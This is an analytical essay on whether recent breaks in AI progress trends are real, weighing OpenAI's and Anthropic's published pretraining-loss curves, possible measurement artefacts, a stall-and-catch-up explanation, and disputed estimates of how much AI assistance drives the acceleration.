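Most of that rise depends on the disclosure. If the developer had again kept the cost secret, extra spending would explain a second high score quite well, because a company that has bought one good result with a bigger budget will probably do it again. If we raise the probability of a second high score given extra spending from 0.05 to 0.40, the probability of a real break is only 0.48.

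The second result also has to be independent of the first. Suppose both models share a base and the same lucky mix of benchmarks, so that noise would repeat half the time. The disclosed result then brings the probability of a real break to 0.68 instead of 0.86. If the second model had instead returned to the old line, with a probability of, say, 0.05 after a real break and 0.80 otherwise, the probability of a real break would have fallen to about 0.04.

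The next table changes the prior for a real break and keeps the other two explanations in the same proportion, four to five.

| Prior for a real break | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The first result multiplies the odds of a real break by 5.4 and the second by 10, so together they multiply the odds by 54, whatever the prior. Two analysts with different priors can agree on the 54 and still disagree about how likely a real break is. AI Impacts' count of historical breaks covers only much larger ones, so it can't settle which prior is right. It is therefore better to publish the multiplier, or a table like this one, than a single probability.

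The split between the other explanations also matters. If the analyst starts with probabilities of 0.70 for extra spending and 0.20 for noise or selection, the first result puts the probability of a real break at 0.29 instead of 0.38. Those starting probabilities might be reasonable for a company that has just opened a large data centre.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The largest recent break in a published series comes from pretraining. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use for shared safety standards.

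The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. To calculate it, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in a text, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

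For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Two straight lines fitted to the released models meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration "very striking".

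At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By November 2026 the fitted line was about 0.10 below the old trend. For comparison, GPT-4.5, which was unusually large for its time, had a loss only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's.

The chart plots loss against release date, so it does not show whether capability per training operation has changed. Raschka asks for the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. That would help interpret GPT-5.5's result, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes was similar to GPT-4.5's. Matching the older model's loss was an efficiency gain if GPT-5.5 needed much less training compute, but not if it needed the same amount.

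GPT-4.5 also fits the extra-compute explanation. Its loss of 0.876 in February 2025 was well below that of models released around the same time, and o3, released two months later, was back at 0.902. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. The sustained fall began with GPT-5.3.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

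A small test set matters less than it may seem, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually hard passage raises all the losses without changing the trend, so only differences between models add noise. Suppose the per-token gap between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.005. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the set might be equivalent to only 1,000 independent tokens, which would raise the error to 0.016. That could shift the estimated date of the break, but it is far too small to produce a fall of 0.10 over several models.

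The tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, is a more specific worry. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a file splits into 300 tokens with the old tokenizer and 280 with the new one. If two models predict the whole file equally well, each with a total loss of 270, the one with the old tokenizer has a loss of 0.90 per token and the other has 0.96.

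A change like that would have hidden about 0.06 of progress in 2024. Adding that back would roughly double the earlier rate, to about 0.04 a year, and cut the ratio from seven to a little under four. If the new tokens were shorter, the correction would go the other way. Either way, a tokenizer change in 2024 could not create a bend in February 2026. Reporting loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

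The most serious weakness is probably the choice of text, which is all code from one company. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A developer that added more code would lower the loss on this test even if the model improved at nothing else, and the test would show a break in general progress that had not happened.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. They considered loss on one fixed text an unfair comparison because the models' training data differed. They trained small models with up to 10^19 operations, combining each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor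 of 3.7. OpenAI's models also differ in their training data. If data matters this much at the frontier, some of the fall in OpenAI's loss comes from changes in data, whose effect a fixed text cannot measure fairly.

The thirteen losses also provide fewer than thirteen independent pieces of evidence. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within about 0.002 of one another, probably because they share the same base model or nearly the same one. Much of the flat stretch of the chart may therefore come from OpenAI measuring one pretraining run several times. The stretch is still flat, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of pretraining research in those years than thirteen independent runs would be.

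### Two stalled years and a catch-up

The LessWrong user gw (2026) accepts the measurements and argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend fits what was already public about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used the computing capacity that had built up.

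The timing fits this account. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If so, that base came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this account the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

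A stall followed by a catch-up can produce a ratio of seven without any change in the pace of research. The fitted loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.12 from February to mid-November. That is 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year. If OpenAI's researchers had found improvements that could lower the loss by 0.047 every year, but the company had put almost none of them into a model until 2026, the chart would look much as it does. The ratio is so large because the stall lowers the earlier rate and the catch-up raises the later one, so the same two years of delayed progress affect the ratio twice.

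Compute could also have caught up with its old trend. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that compute per training run grows about 4.5-fold a year. A company that kept its compute flat for two years and then returned to that trend nine months later would multiply its compute by about 60. How much this lowers the loss depends on the ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's, which OpenAI has not published. If the ratio was ten, a 60-fold increase would lower the loss by 0.05, half of the gap from the old trend. If it was three, the increase would lower the loss by about 0.105, the whole gap, and capability per training operation would not have improved beyond its old trend.

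In 2027, the loss should fall by another 0.08 in six months if the faster rate lasts, but by about 0.02 if the catch-up is over and OpenAI continues at its long-run rate. That difference is twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, so two or three new base models should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model from November whose loss is clearly below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which favours a continued fall. But Cotra and colleagues left it out of their fit, and it is hard to place on the time axis because OpenAI dated it by its evaluation and the released models by their release. Dating it by evaluation places it earlier than a release date would, which makes the line steeper. A continued fall could also be part of an unfinished catch-up.

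### A break in loss without a break in the index

OpenAI's loss breaks trend in 2026 but the ECI does not. METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that it describes as less carefully reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If a model with a better base gained less from long reasoning than its predecessors did, its loss could drop sharply while its index score rose at the usual pace.

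From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index, the AECI, rose by 10 points. A single pair of models cannot establish that this ratio holds, but if it did, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. The ECI frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Either a given fall in loss now brings much less capability than it did, or the fall in loss on OpenAI's code overstates the general improvement. METR's hypothesis is a version of the first possibility, and the second would favour the artefact explanation.

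Cotra also hoped that other companies would publish their losses, and on 4 December Anthropic's Kaplan released a loss curve that begins with Claude 1 in 2023. 机器之心 reports that the curve's last three points are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Because the model stands out on both measures, an artefact of either one is less likely, though Anthropic produced both figures.

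Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Any model will have a lower loss on text full of predictable code than on varied prose. Even slopes in loss units depend on the text, because a model has less room to improve on text that it already predicts well. An outsider can compare at most the date of a bend and, roughly, the ratio of the rates on either side. Scoring both companies' models per character on a joint test set would allow a fuller comparison.

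Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Anthropic used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
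| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 index points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

An analyst who watched only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration, and watching only the index may mean missing an improvement in pretraining until reinforcement learning makes use of it. Kaplan's other objections also matter for testing. Developers can shift a loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test, and a company subject to a limit would have a reason to do so. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which would weaken any relation analysts had already estimated between loss and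 capability.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Even if a break is real and no artefact or budget explains it, its cause matters because some causes reinforce themselves while others eventually stop producing gains. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Lorica adds that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

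The timing does not fit a simple version of the AI explanation well. The faster period on Anthropic's index starts in October 2025, but researchers built that autumn's models with the assistants available months earlier. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to appear in a released model. In METR's view, one set of causes started the acceleration and another sustained it. This avoids the timing problem and is possible, but the second set would have to take over just as the first faded.

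nostalgebraist needs only one cause, large-scale reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's own doubling in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. A doubling without AI help has therefore happened at least once, so a doubling by itself is poor evidence of AI help.

Progress driven by a shift of training compute to reinforcement learning should slow within a year or two, while progress driven by AI assistance should speed up with each better model. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 2% to 50% multiplies the compute spent on it by 25, in addition to any growth in total compute, but the share can then at most double. dprkay suspects that the share is already very high. The unreleased models in METR's chart, which continue to move further from the old trend,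 are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's speed-up has begun to fade.

Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but objects to the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

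Labour includes the work that AI does. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of the additional labour comes from new staff, and if hiring had increased labour by a fifth, AI's part would fall to about 40%. Tadepalli's estimate is also below half, and he says it does not depend on this formula. METR's statement that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not affect his argument, which concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments.

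Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In the same example, progress became twice as fast. With the extra compute but no help from AI, it would have been 1.37 times as fast as before, so by that definition AI accounts for 63% of the speed-up. With AI's help but no extra compute, it would have been 1.46 times as fast, so compute accounts for 54%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. Someone who thinks Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying could credit AI with nearly all of the speed-up. Figures of 80% and below 50% are therefore compatible with the same events, though they have different consequences for policy. Tadepalli takes his result as a reason to favour rules that restrict R&D compute.

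METR's interviews give some support to hiring as an explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the published assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay also guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. That is a large increase, but hiring would have to speed up to explain an acceleration, because the old trend already included steady growth in staff.

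Researchers' own impressions of AI's help deserve less weight than measured output. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is probably weak evidence about 2026. But the trial does show that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's assessment drew partly on employee surveys and interviews, which have this weakness, though it also used benchmark results and staffing data.

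Spending on AI assistance offers a more direct test. If assistance drives progress, OpenAI's models should improve faster in the months after its researchers spend more on it, and chip purchases and hiring should not fully explain the speedup. From a chart OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that token spending per researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, reaching $7,500 a day at the 90th percentile. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable, which would limit how long the effect could compound unless tokens get cheaper.

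Outsiders may soon have better data. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to track several measures together, including how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Figures for experiment compute, researcher numbers and AI spending at several companies over the same months would help answer the causal question. If companies with similar coding tools but different growth in compute sped up by the same amount, that would support METR's attribution, while Tadepalli's would look more plausible if their speed-ups rose with their growth in compute.
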